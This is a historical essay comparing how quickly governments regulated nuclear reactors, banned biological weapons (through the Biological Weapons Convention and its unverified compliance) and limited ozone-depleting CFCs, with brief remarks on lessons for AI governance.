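The Commission managed to regulate so early because it could start licensing reactors before anyone had answered the main safety questions, and leave those questions to the second step. The danger was that by then the company would have spent a great deal of money.

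### The Fermi reactor

The rules had an awkward first test on 7 January 1956, when the Power Reactor Development Company, a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison, applied to build the reactor later named after Enrico Fermi. The site was on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from Detroit and 30 from Toledo. The reactor was to be a fast breeder, which makes more nuclear fuel than it uses, and engineers knew much less about breeders than about ordinary water-cooled reactors.

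In an internal report, the safeguards committee told the Commission that there was not enough information to be sure the reactor could run there without danger to the public. It also doubted the company could settle the open questions on its own schedule.

Congress learned of the committee's doubts more or less by accident. At a budget hearing in June 1956, Lewis Strauss, the Commission's chairman, wanted to show that industry was making progress. He said he would attend the groundbreaking for a reactor on 8 August, although the reactor did not yet have a permit. The next day another commissioner, Thomas Murray, disclosed the committee's doubts while arguing for more research money. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the Commission for Congress, demanded the report. The Commission would release it only if the Joint Committee kept it confidential, and refused to give the governor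 of Michigan a copy.

The Commission's staff were more optimistic than the outside experts because the company had promised to run tests. On 2 August the commissioners voted three to one for the permit, with Murray against, and inserted the word "conditional". Harold Vance, who voted in favour, conceded that they would not ordinarily issue a permit before satisfying themselves about safety, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

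The rest of the chronology comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Power Reactor Development Co. v. International Union* (1961):

- **4 August 1956:** The Commission issued the permit without a public hearing, just under seven months after the application.
- **31 August 1956:** Three trade unions asked to intervene against it.
- **January to August 1957:** An examiner held hearings.
- **26 May 1959:** The Commission confirmed the permit.
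- **10 June 1960:** A federal appeals court set that decision aside, because the Commission had not made the definite finding of safety that it would need for an operating licence.
- **12 June 1961:** The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court and upheld the permit.

The courts took nearly five years after the permit was issued to settle whether it was lawful, and the company was already building in 1958.

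Justice Brennan wrote for the majority that Congress had intended a step-by-step procedure. Reactor technology was changing quickly, and engineers might solve problems during construction that had looked impossible beforehand. The company was building at its own risk, and the Commission had no authority to consider what it had spent when deciding on the operating licence.

Justice Douglas, dissenting with Justice Black, did not believe that last part would hold. Once a company has spent millions, he wrote, the momentum is on its side, and no agency wants to be "the architect of a 'white elephant'". Senator Hubert Humphrey had raised the same worry in 1954. He proposed an amendment but withdrew it after the senator managing the bill assured him it was unnecessary.

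The reactor received its operating licence in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and some of the fuel melted, though without a serious release of radiation. The accident seems to support Douglas, but only weakly, because the company had spent years on tests between the permit and the licence, and nobody can tell from the outcome whether the money already spent influenced the Commission.

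### Insurance, and a study of the worst case

Companies also wanted more legislation, because they could not fully insure themselves against a reactor accident. Private insurers would cover a reactor for up to $60 million, more than they offered any other industry, but a bad accident could cost far more. Consolidated Edison said it would not load fuel at its Indian Point plant near New York until this gap in coverage was closed. General Electric told Congress in 1957 that it would stop work on the Dresden station in Illinois if the gap remained.

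WASH-740, a report by Brookhaven National Laboratory for the Commission, published in March 1957, estimated how bad a reactor accident could be. It assumed that a large reactor about 30 miles from a major city released half of its radioactive fission products into the air. In the worst case, about 3,400 people would die, 43,000 would be injured or ill, and property damage would reach $7 billion. The experts considered such an accident extremely unlikely, but they had almost no operating experience from which to calculate its probability.

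Five months later Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added $500 million of government cover to the private $60 million. Together they would have paid for 8% of the property damage in Brookhaven's worst case. Congress could vote more money after an accident but was not required to. According to Walker and Wellock, Senator Clinton Anderson chose the $500 million rather arbitrarily, because he did not want to give the industry unlimited cover. The Commission had at first opposed any fixed limit because nobody could reliably estimate the damage.

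Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee during the Fermi dispute, responded to it by adding clauses to the same bill. They made the safeguards committee a statutory body, required it to publish its reports on licence applications, and required a public hearing on every reactor application. The Commission opposed all three changes but accepted them because it wanted the insurance. The reforms therefore became law about a year after the Fermi permit, without anyone having been hurt. I suspect they would have taken longer in a separate bill.

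### Promoter and regulator

The 1954 Act had charged the Commission with making nuclear weapons, encouraging nuclear power, and protecting the public from it. The last two often conflicted. Willard Libby, a commissioner, said in 1955 that the "great hazard" was that unnecessary regulation would kill the industry at birth. Walker and Wellock describe the Commission's early rules as a careful use of the science of the time and do not think it neglected safety, but they find that it treated industrial growth as the more immediate need. Officials more readily assumed that someone would solve the safety problems than that companies would build reactors.

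After the Fermi permit, Anderson asked the Joint Committee's staff whether separate agencies should promote and regulate nuclear power. The staff advised against it for the time being, mainly because a purely regulatory agency would struggle to recruit qualified people. The objection was reasonable in 1957, when nearly everyone who understood reactors worked for the government or its contractors, but it weakened as the industry grew.

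Congress split the Commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of October 1974, while reorganising energy policy after the oil embargo. Walker and Wellock (2024) note in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2024* that the Act created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The new agency opened in January 1975, and promotion went to a separate energy research agency. The split came 20 years after the Act that created the conflict, and about 18 years after Anderson's request.

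This is by far the longest delay in the American record on nuclear power. It concerned the independence of a regulator that already existed, which shows that a government can pass a law early and still leave a known fault in it for decades.

### After the accidents

Britain's first serious reactor accident came in October 1957, when a reactor at Windscale, on the coast of north-west England, caught fire. The reactor made plutonium for weapons and belonged to the Atomic Energy Authority, a state body. The fire released radioactive iodine, and officials stopped the sale of milk from about 200 square miles of farmland.

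Parliament passed the Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act in July 1959, 21 months after the Windscale fire, and an inspectorate began work in 1960. But the Act exempted the Atomic Energy Authority, whose reactor had caught fire, from licensing. The fire was also not the only reason for the Act. As the title suggests, half of its purpose was insurance, and Britain would have needed liability rules for its new civilian power stations even without the fire.

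The American response to Three Mile Island took slightly less time. A reactor at the Pennsylvania plant partly melted on 28 March 1979, and officials had to consider evacuating the area without good plans. The NRC proposed new emergency-planning rules in December 1979 and published the final version on 19 August 1980, nearly 17 months after the accident. The rules took effect on 3 November, after 19 months. By comparison, Wedd counts four months from the accident to a reactor shutdown. The new rules required state and local governments, as well as the plant's owner, to have workable plans for direct exposure within about 10 miles of a reactor and for contaminated food within 50 miles.

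A joint task force of the NRC and the Environmental Protection Agency had recommended these distances in December 1978, three months before the accident. The United States already had a regulator with the legal power to write the rules, and most of the technical work was done, but the rules still took about a year and a half.

### Rewriting the rules in eighteen months

A recent American attempt shows how fast a regulator can go without an accident, when a president orders it to. Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14300 on 23 May 2025. The text, in the Federal Register's *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), blames the NRC for trying to protect Americans from the most remote risks while ignoring the cost of having too few reactors. It gave the agency nine months to propose a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and 18 months, until 23 November 2026, to complete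 it. The new rules must also limit a decision on any new reactor to 18 months, which is a separate deadline. (The Fermi consortium got its construction permit in seven.)

The NRC fell behind schedule early. Its timetable, *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, listed 28 rules as of 12 March 2026. Three were complete, including one on freedom-of-information requests. Sixteen were still at the proposal stage, and all of them had publication dates after the nine-month deadline.

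The NRC was supposed to publish every proposal by the end of June. Its broad rewrite of reactor licensing and oversight appeared only in September (gHale, 2026, *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed*), which left about ten weeks for public comment, revision and a final rule. That month the NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the overhaul would run "well into next year" (Murphy, 2026, *US nuclear regulator's overhaul of rules to run well into 2027*).

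Several important rules did become final that autumn. On 22 October the NRC finalized a rule letting companies reuse safety data from reactors tested by the Energy and Defense departments. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data* reports that the agency called this the first major change to its reactor regulations under the order. By then, 17 of the 18 months had passed. The guidance on how to use the rule came out on 23 November, the last day of that period, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

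A second rule speeds up the hearings at which opponents can contest a licence. The NRC proposed it on 3 March 2026 and published the final version eight months later, on 3 November, after dropping two proposals, including a limit on representation by non-lawyers. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) calls the final rule the most significant change to the agency's procedures since 2004, and it applies to cases announced from 3 December. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026), hearings that often took years must now finish within 18, 12 or 6 months, depending on the complexity of the case.

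The safeguards committee is also losing some of its work. A rule published on 17 November limits it mostly to reviews required by statute and ends the requirement that the NRC refer licence renewals to it. The rule takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless significant objections arrive by 17 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026).

Eight months for a major rule is quick by the agency's standards. A separate change to its environmental reviews took 21 months, from proposal in July 2024 to entry into force in April 2026. Rules creating an optional licensing route for advanced reactors became final in March 2026 (Campbell, *Navigating Nuclear*, 2026). *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) traces them to a 2019 act of Congress, about seven years earlier.

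The speed had drawbacks. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency was losing its most experienced people. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a think tank, says the president's orders have compromised the NRC's independence, partly because the agency now needs White House approval to change its rules. Nieh rejects that claim. One of the orders also makes facilitating nuclear power part of the agency's mission, citing a 2024 act of Congress. This change brings back a little of the conflict that Congress tried to end in 1974.

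These months are also a poor guide to how fast a government could tighten its rules. Most of the changes helped companies that want to build reactors, so they had little reason to fight them. Rules that cost an industry money would probably meet more resistance, while the agency writes them and afterwards in court.

### Did the law come early because the state owned the technology?

One explanation for the early American law is that the government already owned what it wanted to regulate. In 1946 it held the reactors, the bomb material and the secrets, and no private industry existed to lobby against a monopoly. After 1954 it still owned the nuclear fuel and lent it to licence holders, so a company that ignored the Commission would have had no fuel for its reactor.

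The history of X-rays and radium supports this explanation. Doctors and manufacturers were using both long before governments regulated them. Scientists learned soon after the discoveries of the 1890s that radiation could cause burns, sterility and cancer. An American committee recommended the first numerical limit on exposure only in 1934, and the recommendation had no legal force. The Atomic Energy Commission made similar limits binding on its licence holders in 1957, some sixty years after the first warnings.

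Vermeer (2024) concludes in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a RAND study of four technologies, that effective control tends to concentrate on physical things because information is much harder to govern. Uranium and reactors, for example, are easy to find and count. Vermeer thinks a system like the nuclear one might suit AI, depending on whether dangerous AI needs large resources and physical equipment that inspectors can monitor.

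Britain's history weakens the claim that state ownership made early licensing easier. The British state also owned its reactors, but it passed no licensing act until 1959, after a fire in one of them. A government that owns a dangerous technology can instruct its own managers, which makes a statute seem less urgent. The American government did not license its own weapons reactors either. State ownership made it easy to pass a law covering private reactors, but did little to bring the state's own reactors under such a law.

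I think it mattered more that the companies needed the law. The 1946 monopoly made private reactors illegal, so companies had to ask Congress for the 1954 Act before they could begin, and they later asked for the insurance act as well. They accepted licensing as one of the conditions. State ownership made it easy to start from a ban, but a legislature can also ban an unlicensed activity when the state owns none of it. That is far easier before companies, investors and customers depend on the activity. AI already has all three, and its developers do not need a new statute to train their next model.

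## Biological weapons: a quick treaty without inspection

No private industry depended on biological weapons, so a ban did not face the commercial resistance that a reactor company could put up. Governments banned their use in war in 1925, but states could lawfully make and store them for almost fifty more years, until the Biological Weapons Convention entered into force in 1975. Once the main governments wanted the Convention, they negotiated it quickly. It had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union broke it on an enormous scale.

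### Why possession stayed lawful

The Geneva Protocol of 17 June 1925 came out of a League of Nations conference on the arms trade. The original proposal covered only poison gas, which armies had used heavily in the First World War. Poland suggested adding biological methods, according to the international lawyer Bakhtiyar Tuzmukhamedov's 2021 introductory note to the Biological Weapons Convention. The Protocol banned the use of both in war but left states free to make and store them.

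Several governments ratified the Geneva Protocol only on condition that they could still use the weapons in retaliation. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, says these reservations in effect reduced the Protocol to a promise not to use the weapons first. The reservations also gave those governments a respectable reason to keep a stock, because they would need weapons to retaliate with.

A League disarmament conference that opened in 1932 worked from a stricter draft, which would have let states answer gas with gas but banned them from using bacteria even in retaliation. The conference closed in 1937 without a treaty. After the Second World War, governments included biological weapons in plans for general disarmament, which failed. The UN General Assembly didn't take chemical and biological weapons out of those plans until December 1966, and it still kept the two together.

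Some governments also wanted to keep the option of using biological weapons. In February 1952, British scientific advisers asked for an assurance that Britain would use them only in retaliation, and Winston Churchill mocked the request, according to CBW Events, a project that compiles a chronology of these weapons. The United States had not ratified the Protocol at the time.

Secrecy helped too. The Japanese army had used biological weapons in China during the Second World War, but very few people had heard of this terrible triggering event. American officials had learned of it in the 1940s while collecting the results of Japanese experiments. Yet *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), an American interagency report, stated that as far as anyone knew, nobody had used biological weapons in modern times.

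### Splitting biological from chemical weapons

On 6 August 1968, five weeks after the Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature, Britain gave the same committee in Geneva a working paper on biological weapons. It proposed to deal with them first and leave chemical weapons for later.

Chemical weapons were harder to ban because armies were still using them, whereas a ban on biological weapons would not have interfered with any war then in progress. The 1969 American report lists the use of chemical weapons in the First World War, by Italy in Abyssinia, by Japan in China, and by Egypt in Yemen as recently as 1967. The United States was using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam and did not accept that the Protocol covered them.

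The British minister Fred Mulley told Parliament that he had put a full draft convention and a draft Security Council resolution before the committee on 10 July 1969 (Hansard, 1969). The draft convention would have banned production and possession as well as use, according to Hansard's *Chemical and Biological Warfare*. It also provided for the UN Secretary-General to investigate automatically if a state complained of a biological attack.

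Few governments were interested at first. CBW Events records that a week before Mulley presented the draft, the American delegate told the committee that his government was "not clear in our own minds" about a separate treaty. The Soviet Union wanted to ban chemical and biological weapons together. It had a serious argument, since a separate treaty on biological weapons, the easier problem, might remove the pressure to deal with chemical ones. This argument proved partly right, as the Chemical Weapons Convention did not open for signature until January 1993, nearly 21 years after the biological one.

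### Nixon gives the weapons up

In the spring of 1969, the American defense secretary, Melvin Laird, asked for an urgent review of chemical and biological weapons. Members of Congress were already pressing for one, partly because thousands of sheep had died near an Army nerve-gas test in Utah the year before. No president had ordered such a review in over 15 years. President Nixon remembered that officials had treated the subject as taboo when he was Eisenhower's vice president.

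The review took just over six months. The Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a catalogue of the government's papers, shows that Laird's own department was late with its contribution and Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, had to extend the deadline. The National Security Council met on 18 November, and Nixon announced his decision a week later.

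Nixon (1969), in *Remarks Announcing Decisions on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs*, announced that the United States would give up all biological weapons, including those meant only to incapacitate, and dispose of its stocks. He said the weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and might cause global epidemics. He also endorsed the principles of the British draft, which until then only Canada had supported. In February 1970 he extended the decision to toxins, the poisons that living organisms produce, after officials argued over whether these counted as chemical or biological.

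*Hypocrisy about biological weapons*, a newspaper column by Jonathan Power (2003), says Nixon privately thought the weapons had little military value. A column is weak evidence for a president's private opinion, but the orders he issued that day also suggest he held this view. *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), published by the Office of the Historian, kept chemical weapons to deter a chemical attack and retaliate, but kept no biological weapons to do the same against a biological attack. The United States also had nuclear weapons, and the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson had argued to officials that a nuclear power had nothing to gain from developing a cheap weapon that poorer countries could copy.

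The memorandum still allowed research into "offensive aspects" of biological agents if it was needed to work out a defence. Someone outside the laboratory can find it hard to tell such research from work on a weapon.

### A treaty text in four months

The Soviet Union changed its position in March 1971 and submitted a draft covering only biological weapons. The final text came directly from this draft, as a British minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1971). On 5 August the United States and the Soviet bloc submitted identical versions. The committee finished on 28 September, the General Assembly approved the text in December by 110 votes to none, and states began signing on 10 April 1972.

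Under Article I, states promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes such as making vaccines. They also promise to destroy any stocks they have or convert them to peaceful use, and not to help anyone else get such weapons.

The Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had tried to avoid this kind of rule for uranium, because whether a state is breaking it depends on the state's motive. A state may grow anthrax for a vaccine but not for a bomb, and the Convention provides no inspectors to check. A state that suspects another of cheating can consult it or complain to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union and the other permanent members had a veto. The final draft dropped the Secretary-General's automatic investigation and the explicit ban on use, which the Convention covers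 only indirectly. Britain declined to sponsor that draft, according to headlines from August 1971 in CBW Events' *UK and the Biological Weapons Convention negotiations*.

Most of the three years between the Convention's signature and its entry into force went on a dispute in the US Senate about chemicals that the Convention does not cover. The Convention needed 22 ratifications, including those of Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union. Nixon had intended his renunciation to help both the Convention and the Geneva Protocol through the Senate, but the Office of the Historian notes that neither got through in his first term. Senators objected to his view that the Protocol allowed tear gas and herbicides in war, and they held up the Convention along with the Protocol. The Ford administration settled the dispute late in 1974 by offering to give up most wartime uses of these chemicals.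 Ford signed the ratifications on 22 January 1975, and the Convention entered into force on 26 March.

| Starting point | Years to signature | Years to entry into force |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva Protocol, 17 June 1925 | 46.8 | 49.8 |
| British working paper, 6 August 1968 | 3.7 | 6.6 |
| British draft, 10 July 1969 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| Nixon's renunciation, 25 November 1969 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| Soviet draft, March 1971 | 1.0 | 4.0 |

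The total delay is best counted from the working paper of 1968, the first formal proposal for a separate treaty on these weapons. By that count it was 6.6 years, or 8.3 if counted from the General Assembly's resolution of December 1966. Negotiations took 2.8 years from the British draft, almost the same as for the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

These times are short largely because the treaty required so little of the governments that had to agree to it. The United States had already renounced its weapons and was disposing of them whether or not anyone signed, and it thought it was losing little of military value. The treaty included no inspections, so negotiators didn't have to agree on them, a problem that had defeated the Baruch Plan and kept underground tests out of the 1963 test ban. A treaty with inspections would have taken longer, and the Soviet Union would probably have refused it in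 1971.

### The Soviet programme

When Nixon renounced the weapons, he addressed the concern about cheating. He said in his written *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), published in the Public Papers of the Presidents, that the decision would not leave the United States vulnerable to surprise, because American intelligence would keep watching other countries' programmes.

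The Soviet Union already had a biological weapons programme when it signed the Convention, and it greatly expanded the programme within about two years. Much of the new work went to Biopreparat, supposedly a civilian organisation that made drugs and vaccines. Ken Alibek, its deputy head until he left for the United States in 1992, said that about 60,000 people worked on the whole programme at its peak. He also said that a plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan could have made 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in less than a year of wartime production. Other specialists have disputed some of Alibek's claims, but not that the programme was huge.

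Western governments had one strong clue in April 1979, when an anthrax outbreak began in the city of Sverdlovsk, in the Urals, that killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States publicly raised the possibility of a weapons accident in March 1980, but it had no right to inspect the site, and American experts argued for years about whether meat was the cause. Meselson, who had helped to persuade officials in 1969, was among those who found the Soviet explanation plausible.

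The truth came out through insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described a programme far larger than Western intelligence had believed. In May 1992 Boris Yeltsin, who had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk during the outbreak, admitted that the military had caused it. Tissue samples that local pathologists had hidden from the authorities showed that the victims had inhaled the bacteria.

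Meselson took a team to the city in 1992 and 1993 and worked out where the victims had been on 2 April 1979. Most had been in a narrow strip downwind of a military laboratory. Animals had died along the same line, up to 50 kilometres away. His team published the results in *Science* in 1994, 15 years after the outbreak.

American intelligence therefore missed most of a programme that ran for about 17 years before Pasechnik defected. The lack of inspection also added to Soviet suspicion of the United States. Alibek wrote that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. He changed his mind only after visiting American sites in December 1991 and finding abandoned or converted buildings.

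### Was the treaty still worth having?

The case against the Convention is that it gave false reassurance. It let the Soviet Union appear disarmed while it built the largest biological arsenal in history.

But it is hard to show that the treaty made the West much less safe. The United States had decided to give up its weapons more than two years before signing. Without a treaty, the Soviet Union might well have expanded its programme anyway, and would not have needed to hide it. Because of the Convention, an accident at Sverdlovsk was evidence that the Soviet Union had broken international law. When Yeltsin's government later wanted to end the programme, it could point to an obligation Russia had already accepted.

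Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the Convention's meetings for two decades, offers the most direct defence of it. In CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026), he concedes that the Convention lacks institutions and formal verification, but points out that biological weapons never became as widespread as many people feared. He gives the Convention a major part of the credit. That is plausible, though the weapons' limited military appeal must explain some of it too. The Convention now has 189 member countries, according to *With 189 Nations Bound By A Bio-Weapons Ban* (Prior, 2026). A rule that almost every government has publicly accepted very likely has some effect on what generals and scientists think they can propose.

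Governments could also build on the rule. The Convention requires each member to prohibit the banned activities on its own territory, and in 2004 the Security Council ordered all states to stop terrorists and other private groups from getting such weapons. So the 1972 treaty was probably better than no treaty, which was the most likely alternative at the time. But governments also expected to strengthen it later, and their efforts to do so have gone badly.

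### Thirty years of trying to add inspection

In 1991 the Convention's members set up a group of experts to study how to verify compliance. A special conference agreed a mandate for negotiations in September 1994 (Dando and Whitby, 2025), and talks on a binding protocol began in January 1995.

By 2001 the negotiators had a long draft that would have required states to declare certain facilities and accept visits to them. The United States rejected it that July. American officials said it would not catch a determined cheat, since a small laboratory is easy to hide and ordinary vaccine equipment can make a weapon. They also said it would expose the secrets of drug companies and American biological defence work. The first objection is partly right, but routine visits might have made a programme of 60,000 people much harder to conceal. The talks stopped in August, after more than six years. Attempts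 to restart them, including one in 2011, also failed (Mathews 2022, *Efforts to Strengthen the BTWC with a Legally Binding Protocol*).

Members put verification back on the agenda in December 2022, when they created a working group to consider it and six other topics. The group decides by consensus. According to CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections, and on to the Meeting* (2025), it could not adopt its final report in December 2025 as planned, and added a session in February 2026.

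The United States had meanwhile appeared to change its position. Donald Trump told the General Assembly in September 2025 that his administration would lead an effort to enforce the Convention with "an AI verification system that everyone can trust", as Fluegel (2025) reports in *For Bioweapons Experts, Trump's UN Speech Presents a Window of Opportunity*. Yet at the August 2026 session, American delegates questioned the words "legally-binding" in the text on verification. Iran and Russia had also objected at earlier sessions.

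By the end of that session, delegates had agreed on 93.5% of the draft report, either formally or in informal talks, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But they can go back on any agreed paragraph if the whole report fails. One of the main remaining disputes is decades old. Some countries want easier access to biological materials and equipment, while exporters insist on deciding for themselves what is safe to sell, as NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes.

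The nearly finished text on verification mostly sets out what a further working group would discuss. If delegates adopt it at their last session, from 7 to 11 December 2026, it will go to a review conference in 2027, after which talks about inspection can start again. The next review conference is due in 2032, when the Convention will have gone 57 years without inspectors, and the group's chairman has warned that any measure the 2027 conference does not put into effect at once may have to wait until then.

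## The ozone layer: from a scientific paper to the Montreal Protocol

People often cite the Montreal Protocol as the model of an environmental treaty that worked. It limits chemicals that destroy ozone, a form of oxygen high in the atmosphere that absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. States signed it in September 1987, 13 years after the scientific warning about these chemicals. Its members tightened it in 1990 and again in 1992, while members of the Biological Weapons Convention have been trying to strengthen that treaty for more than thirty years.

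### One chlorine atom, thousands of ozone molecules

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They do not burn, are barely toxic and react with almost nothing, so they were much safer than the early refrigerants that sometimes killed people. The chemical company DuPont sold them as Freon and later found that they worked well as a propellant in spray cans. By 1968, according to Visionlearning's *Scientific Research*, annual sales of these cans had reached 2.3 billion.

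Molina and Rowland, in *Stratospheric sink for chlorofluoromethanes* (1974), worked out what happened to the gas after it left the can. The two chemists, at the University of California, Irvine, published their paper in *Nature* on 28 June 1974. They described a chain of events:

1. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they last for decades and slowly drift up into the stratosphere, the layer that holds most of the ozone.
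2. Ultraviolet light there is strong enough to split a CFC molecule and release a chlorine atom.
3. The chlorine atom takes one oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, leaving ordinary oxygen.
4. The resulting chlorine monoxide meets a loose oxygen atom and gives up its own, which frees the chlorine to attack more ozone.

In chemical notation, the last two steps are:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

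The chlorine comes out of the cycle unchanged, so a small amount can destroy a lot of ozone. A teaching slide from Columbia University says each chlorine atom destroys about 10,000 ozone molecules, and other accounts give figures as high as 100,000. The cycle stops when the chlorine ends up in a more stable compound that eventually sinks and washes out in rain.

The mechanism held up well, but nobody could say how much ozone would disappear. The amount depended on dozens of other reactions, and chemists had measured some of their rates badly or not at all. Ozone levels also vary naturally by several percent, enough to hide a small loss, so the case against CFCs rested on calculation for the next eleven years.

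### The American ban on spray cans

A House subcommittee held hearings in December 1974, less than six months after the paper. A federal task force called the hazard a legitimate cause for concern in June 1975 but wanted to hear from the National Academy of Sciences before regulating. Oregon banned CFC spray cans that same month.

The academy's report was delayed because Rowland and Molina realised early in 1976 that some chlorine would combine with nitrogen compounds to form chlorine nitrate, which does not attack ozone. This lowered the expected loss, and the panel had to redo its calculations. When the report appeared in September, its best estimate was that emissions at the 1973 rate would eventually destroy about 7% of the ozone, though the figure could be anywhere from 2% to 20%. The academy thought some regulation would almost certainly be necessary, but that the government could wait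 up to two years for better measurements.

That autumn, federal agencies announced they would phase out the propellants anyway. In August 1977, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to require the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to control any substance that "may reasonably be anticipated" to affect the stratosphere and endanger public health. Congress deliberately chose this low standard of proof because certainty might come only after the damage was done.

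The EPA and the Food and Drug Administration published their rules for the aerosol ban on 17 March 1978. They used a 1976 law on toxic substances and the existing food and drug law, not this new power. Companies had to stop making most CFC spray cans on 15 December 1978. The United States therefore published a ban 3.7 years after the warning and could enforce it after 4.5 years.

The agencies had picked the easiest target. Spray cans accounted for about half of American CFC use, and manufacturers could replace the propellant with cheap hydrocarbons or sell a pump or a roll-on instead. Many shoppers had already switched. The rules did not cover refrigerators, air conditioners, foam or the solvents that cleaned electronic parts, where companies had no such simple replacements for CFCs.

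Canada, Sweden and Norway restricted spray cans too. In 1980 the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, told its members to cut CFC use in aerosols by 30% from the 1976 level and not to add production capacity. The capacity limit had little effect, because European factories were running well below capacity and could increase output for years.

### Why nothing more happened in the early 1980s

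In October 1980, the EPA proposed a freeze on the remaining American uses of CFCs. Ronald Reagan won the presidency a month later, and his appointees at the agency, who wanted to reduce regulation, let the proposal lapse. Meanwhile, producers and users of CFCs had formed a lobby group, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. DuPont cut back its research on substitutes because it saw little chance of selling a more expensive product if CFCs stayed legal.

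The science also seemed to be getting less alarming. The academy kept updating its estimate of how much ozone would eventually disappear if CFC emissions stayed roughly constant:

| Academy report | Estimated eventual loss |
|---|---|
| 1976 | about 7% |
| 1979 | about 16% |
| 1982 | 5–9% |
| 1984 | 2–4% |

Within eight years the estimate had more than doubled and then fallen by three quarters, mostly because chemists had remeasured a few reactions. Those swings should have worried an official who read the whole table, though one who read only the last two rows could reasonably conclude that the problem was shrinking. The estimates also assumed constant emissions, but world demand for CFCs, which had dipped after the aerosol bans and a recession, began to grow again around 1983.

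European governments had another reason to resist because their producers, including ICI in Britain, Atochem in France and Hoechst in West Germany, exported a large share of what they made. Many European officials also suspected that the Americans were using environmental concern as a pretext for commercial advantage and that DuPont had substitutes ready to sell.

### A convention with no limits in it

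Formal international talks began in Stockholm in January 1982, under the UN Environment Programme. By 1983 the Nordic countries, Canada, Switzerland and the United States wanted a worldwide ban on CFC spray cans, while the European Community preferred a cap on production capacity. Each side proposed what it had already done at home, so that the other would bear the cost.

Delegates could not settle this, so they adopted only what they could agree on. The Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer, adopted on 22 March 1985, commits states to cooperate in research and monitoring and to exchange information, but it does not require them to cut production of any chemical.

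The Vienna Convention is an early example of a two-stage method. States first agree on a framework that sets out a shared aim and the procedures for meeting and voting, then add protocols with actual limits. They later copied this approach for the climate treaties. A state had to join the Convention before it could ratify a protocol under it, as LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* notes.

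A framework convention lets governments sign something before they agree on the most difficult terms, and it keeps them meeting, but it can also give them an excuse to stop there. In Vienna, delegates passed a separate resolution that reopened the talks on limits and aimed for a protocol by 1987. Without that date, the Convention might have gone without a protocol for a long time.

### A hole that no model had predicted

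Eight weeks later, on 16 May 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported in *Nature* that spring ozone over their station at Halley Bay had fallen by more than a third since the early 1970s. American satellites had also recorded the low values, but software had flagged them as suspect. NASA scientists confirmed the loss, which covered an area larger than the United States, only after going back to the data.

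The academy had most recently estimated a loss of 2–4% many decades in the future, so the existing models were missing something. Farman's team suspected chlorine. Other scientists thought that changing winds were bringing ozone-poor air up from below, or that a peak in solar activity had produced nitrogen compounds that destroyed ozone. Either explanation would have meant that CFCs were not the cause, at least in Antarctica.

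In 1986 the American chemist Susan Solomon and colleagues correctly proposed that the Antarctic ozone loss was caused by reactions on thin clouds that form in the extreme cold of winter. On the surface of the cloud particles, chlorine nitrate reacts with hydrogen chloride and releases chlorine in a form that sunlight quickly splits when spring arrives. The discovery of chlorine nitrate had made the danger look smaller in 1976.

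### DuPont, and nine months of talks

By 1986 DuPont faced the prospect of American rules that would not apply to its European rivals. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the EPA for abandoning the 1980 proposal, and under the settlement the agency had to decide by 1987 whether to regulate. In 1986 an assessment led by NASA and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) warned that continued growth in CFC use could cause large losses of ozone. That September the industry's lobby group accepted the idea of an international limit on growth, and DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, endorsed one later that month. The company said it could have substitutes on the market in about five years if regulation created demand for them.

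In 1986 DuPont asked for a limit on the growth of CFCs. Fear of American rules that would not apply to its competitors explains this shift better than the hope of profit. DuPont was ahead in research on substitutes, which would sell for more than CFCs, but a company trying to force its customers onto new products would have wanted cuts. As late as 4 March 1988, its chairman told three senators that the evidence did not justify dramatic reductions. He reversed himself within three weeks, after a panel of scientists reported that ozone was falling over the northern hemisphere as well. Profit from substitutes probably mattered more once a phase-out looked inevitable.

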